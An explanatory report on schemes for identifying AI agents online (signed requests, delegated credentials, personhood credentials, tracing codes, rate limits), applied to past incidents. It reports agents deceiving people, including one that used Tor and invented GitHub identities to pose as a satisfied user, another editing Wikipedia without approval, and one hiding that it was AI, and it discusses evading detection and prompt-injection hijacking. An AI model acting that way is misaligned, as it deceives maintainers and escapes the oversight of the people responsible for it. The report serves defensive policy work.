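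*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to hold operators responsible and to repair damage. "Identity binding" would link an agent to a legal person without publishing that person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action, much as internet providers do with their customers' details. Websites could also give agents a separate interface, so that an administrator could shut out all agents during an emergency while people kept editing.

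The paper also proposes a system for people and other agents to report harmful agents. It would need a good filter, because attackers could bury real reports under false ones. False reports buried real ones at the curl project, though no attacker intended this.

Rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, have an advantage over IDs because they are useful even if few others adopt them. But Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that operators may supervise their agents less if someone else will undo the mistakes. Wikipedia's reverts already shift this work from operators to volunteers. The paper suggests offering rollbacks only to users who pay an insurance premium or part of the cost, but it would be hard to collect either from an anonymous operator.

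Most of these proposals have not yet been put into practice. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to tell whether they would work at scale. Chan, Kolt and colleagues themselves recommended only limited experiments, and thought services should still admit agents without IDs.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Websites recognise honest bots mainly by the name a bot sends or by its internet address. Anyone can send a false name, and companies often rent addresses that somebody else used before. Web Bot Auth replaces these with signatures. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current design, which works like this for a company whose agents visit a code-hosting site:

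1. The company creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When an agent visits the hosting site, its software signs the request with the private key. The signature covers at least the hosting site's name, the address of the published key, and the times when the signature was made and expires.
3. The agent sends the request, the signature and the key's address together.
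4. The hosting site fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later visits.
5. It checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the request was signed by somebody who holds a key that the company published.
6. It applies its own rules to that company's address, for example by allowing more requests or blocking them all.

A company can sign its agent's requests without approval from a central authority. But a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is malicious or whether anyone authorised the request. A company with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that the signature doesn't prove a language model is involved either, since an ordinary script can use the same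 key.

The minimum signature also does not cover the content of the request. Someone who intercepted it could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired, and the draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. A site that accepts code or edits should therefore require a signature that covers the content.

If a thief steals the private key, the company can remove the matching public key from its website, but other sites will accept the stolen key until they refresh their copies. The design has no faster way to cancel a stolen key. This would be best fixed before many sites depend on the protocol, because adoption of later fixes can be slow. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of the system that directs traffic between internet networks, which does not verify the routes that networks announce. In 2008, a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within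 Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide, yet networks have been slow to adopt a version that verifies routes.

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took on the draft in September 2026. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, and Major works at Google. Cloudflare already runs a programme for signed agents, and the web servers Apache and Caddy have add-ons. Maintainers see the result of a signature check only if the hosting site shows it next to the pull request.

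### Credentials that name the agent and its user

Many websites use a standard called OAuth to let users give an app limited access to their accounts. Once the user approves, the website gives the app a token. An agent can use such a token too, but the website then often can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), written for the standards body OpenID Foundation, Tobin South and colleagues recommend replacing this impersonation with delegation, in which the credential names both the user and the agent.

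*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a credential, built on OAuth, that a website could use to check that a visitor is an AI agent, which person it acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. A maintainer could let an agent label issues in one repository until six o'clock. If an attacker then hijacked the agent through prompt injection, they could mislabel issues but not publish a release.

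Agents often pass work to other agents, and permissions could spread with it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the OpenID Connect login standard, would bar agents from passing on more permissions than they have. It also recommends time limits on delegations and calls for a way to cancel them.

These credentials work only when the agent uses them. An agent controlling a browser where its user is already logged in can click the same buttons as the user, and the website receives no separate credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes this as a serious gap that signed requests may help close.

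The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on identifying agents, but not on a rule. In February 2026 it published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the draft proposes a demonstration with commercially available products, followed by a practical guide for organisations that use agents. The draft received more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo, who co-wrote it, was due to discuss the next steps on 10 November in a conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). A guide for organisations that manage their own agents may eventually improve the tools everyone uses, but it won't cover how Wikipedia should handle agents run by outsiders.

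### Proving that a person exists without naming them

Personhood credentials identify people instead of agents. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) set two requirements in *Personhood credentials*: an issuer must give each person only one credential, and its use must be untraceable from one website to another, even if the websites and the issuer work together.

A government office, for example, could check that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, and then put a credential on their phone. When the person joins a website, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one, and creates a pseudonym for that website only. If the person tries to open a second account there, the phone produces the same pseudonym, so the website can refuse. The website can also ban the pseudonym, which prevents the person from returning under another name.

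Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but if a website accepts credentials from four issuers, one person may be able to open four accounts. A credential also proves that a person obtained it without proving that a person is using the account. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could hand their verified account to an AI, and argue that the credentials are useful because they limit each person to a few accounts.

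World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, runs a large system of this general kind. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, about 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, but only around 1.1 million in North America. Users can verify themselves with a selfie, a government document or an iris scan, and each website's operator chooses which to accept. The selfie is the weakest of these because AI can now generate realistic faces.

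In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, which lets verified people lend their proof of personhood to an agent (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that AgentKit now works with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw. TomWikiAssist and MJ Rathbun both ran on OpenClaw, so their operators could have used a tool like AgentKit if Wikipedia or GitHub had asked for this kind of proof.

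### How the schemes would have handled real incidents

The table assumes that the website involved supported each scheme.

| Incident | Signed requests | Delegated credentials | Personhood credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 opens GitHub accounts under false names | No help, since it could send unsigned requests | No help, since it was not using anyone's account | Strong help if required for every new account |
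| TomWikiAssist edits Wikipedia without approval | Reveal an agent from its first edit, if its software signs | Also name its operator | Show that a person is responsible, but not that an agent is editing |
| A thief publishes malware from an axios maintainer's account | No help | Little help, since the thief had the whole account | No help at sign-up, but a new check before each release might stop the thief |
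| Several test runs share one GitHub account | Show one company, unless each run has its own key | Distinguish the runs, if each has its own token | No help in distinguishing them |

The operator in the first case was a government institute that would presumably have followed any identification rule, but its agent chose to use Tor and invent names. The institute could have added a signature to all traffic leaving its test machines, but an encrypted connection through Tor would have hidden the requests from the software adding it. For the signature to work, the institute would have had to block Tor, and blocking Tor would have been a more useful precaution than the signature.

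A personhood requirement would have been more effective. If the institute's staff had lent the agent a credential, the agent could have opened one GitHub account but not a second to pose as a satisfied user. Demir would still have had to find the malware, but he would have argued with one account instead of two.

TomWikiAssist is the easiest case for these schemes because it said it was an agent as soon as editors asked. If OpenClaw had added a signature by default, editors would have known about the agent even though Jacobs hadn't applied for bot approval.

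When many runs share an account, each run needs its own identifier, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. The operator's systems should assign it, because an agent that steals another run's token could also copy an identifier stored beside it.

### Tracing an agent that never registered

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find an agent's operator after the fact, without requiring agents to carry an ID. An authorized investigator, such as a website's abuse team, puts a distinctive code in a message the agent is likely to read. The agent's software sends the message to its model. The investigator then asks the company hosting the model to search its records from a short period for the code. A match leads to the customer's account.

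An operator could write software that rewords every message before the model sees it. To counter this, the researchers use a distinctive combination of meanings, such as an unusual topic and tone, that the agent needs to respond sensibly, so removing it would make the agent worse at its task. In their tests, simple codes worked almost perfectly when operators weren't trying to evade them, and the meaning-based versions withstood rewording.

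This might have helped Shambaugh, who could exchange comments with MJ Rathbun. The agent's operator switched between models, but a match at any one company could have identified an account. GitHub would probably have had to make the request, because the companies should not search their customers' conversations for anyone who asks. The researchers want the companies to verify, limit and record such requests. The method doesn't work for operators who run a model on their own computers.

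### What to do with newcomers who show no ID

A missing signature is almost no help to an administrator judging whether an account is dangerous. Suppose agents run 200 of the 1,000 new accounts on a website, and 150 of these agents sign their requests. The 850 unsigned accounts include the other 50 agents. If five of those 50 are malicious, malicious agents make up 0.59% of the unsigned accounts, compared with 0.5% of all new accounts. Meunier and Major likewise warn that an unsigned request is not evidence that the sender is automated, human or evading anything.

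Adler and colleagues are more optimistic about voluntary identification. They argue that if trustworthy operators can easily use a credential to prove that a real person stands behind their agent, most will do so, and people will start to distrust agents without one. This is plausible for agents that disclose that they are agents. But as long as most human contributors also have no credential, the lack of one wouldn't raise suspicion about an agent like Kai Gritun, whose profile did not mention AI.

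Websites can look for agents that hide what they are. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that in 89% of cases, Browser Use, a tool that lets models control a browser, broke a rule about how browsers label their requests. But another tool, Skyvern, looked almost like a normal browser, and Browser Use's makers could correct its labels.

A better use of voluntary identification is to decide how much a newcomer may do before anyone knows them. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting the rate of requests from visitors without an ID, and *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) also recommends different levels of access instead of simply admitting or blocking visitors. GitHub, for example, could limit each unidentified newcomer to five pull requests a week across the whole site. That would inconvenience few beginners, but would have cut Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests in two weeks to ten. Its operator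 would have needed 11 accounts to send them all in that time, and a personhood requirement would make that many accounts much harder to get.

Such limits help against floods, but not against a single malicious pull request like the one sent to myNetwork. Reviewers also shouldn't be less careful with an agent because it has an ID, since dishonest operators may have the most reason to get one. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite research on TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

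### Anonymity, exclusion, gatekeepers and rented identities

Many people contribute to open projects under a pseudonym, sometimes because their government or employer would punish them. If websites start asking for identification to keep out agents, these people may leave. Supporters reply that the schemes need not reveal names. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people, and personhood credentials are meant to be untraceable. This addresses the fear that a website will learn somebody's name, but other clues, such as their internet address, can still identify them. Adler and colleagues also concede that readers may start to discount anyone without a credential. Identity binding carries more risk, because the intermediary's list of names could leak or a government could demand it.

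Some people can't get a credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may struggle to obtain one. Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers that use different kinds of check, and requiring the credential only for extra features. They add that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity, so a well-designed credential could give some of them access they don't have now. That depends on issuers reaching them, and World's sign-ups so far are a small fraction of that number. Until then, a wiki that required a credential for every edit would lose some of the contributors it most needs, such as speakers of languages with few editors.

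Identification systems could also give too much power to those who run them. A government that issues credentials could refuse them to dissidents, and a company that filters traffic for many websites could decide which agents get to use them. Web Bot Auth reduces this risk in principle because anyone with a website can publish a key, but websites may still admit only the agents on a large company's list. Chan, Wei and colleagues also expect that dominant companies could benefit from refusing to recognise their competitors' IDs. Audits, open software and several competing issuers would help, though having more issuers also lets each person open more accounts.

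People can also sell or lend a credential. Supporters argue that a lender risks a ban, and that an attacker has to pay for every additional account. That expense protects against bulk spam much better than against a targeted attack. If renting a credential cost $50, the July agent's two GitHub accounts would have cost $100, which wouldn't deter a serious attacker. Under a limit of 20 packages a day, the IndonesianFoods spammer would have needed 430 accounts, which would have cost $21,500.

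### Who should have to identify an agent

An operator knows what they asked an agent to do and can stop it, so they should have to provide a working contact. But an operator who ignores Wikipedia's bot policy may ignore this duty too. Developers and the makers of agent software could make identification the default, which would reach careless operators who don't read a project's rules. They can't enforce it on people who modify the software or run their own model. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that honest people who run their own agents could get IDs from a free automatic service, like the one that gives small websites security certificates.

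Only the website can refuse an agent that has no ID. GitHub and PyPI could build such a check once for all their projects, but DseWiki's lone moderator could not. Chan, Kolt and colleagues would limit any legal requirement to activities with large effects, such as making big financial transactions and contacting people. Publishing a package that thousands of machines install automatically seems to be such an activity, but correcting a spelling mistake on a wiki is not.

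Existing disclosure law requires less than these proposals. Chan, Kolt and colleagues cite Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, as an example of a duty to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system, but note that those people may still not know which system it is. In the United States, Adler and colleagues describe a 2023 federal bill on bot disclosure that had not become law when they wrote. Like the state-level rules they mention, it covered disclosure of AI use but not the user's identity. Matplotlib's maintainers already knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent, and a notice of that kind would not have shown them whom to ask to switch it off.
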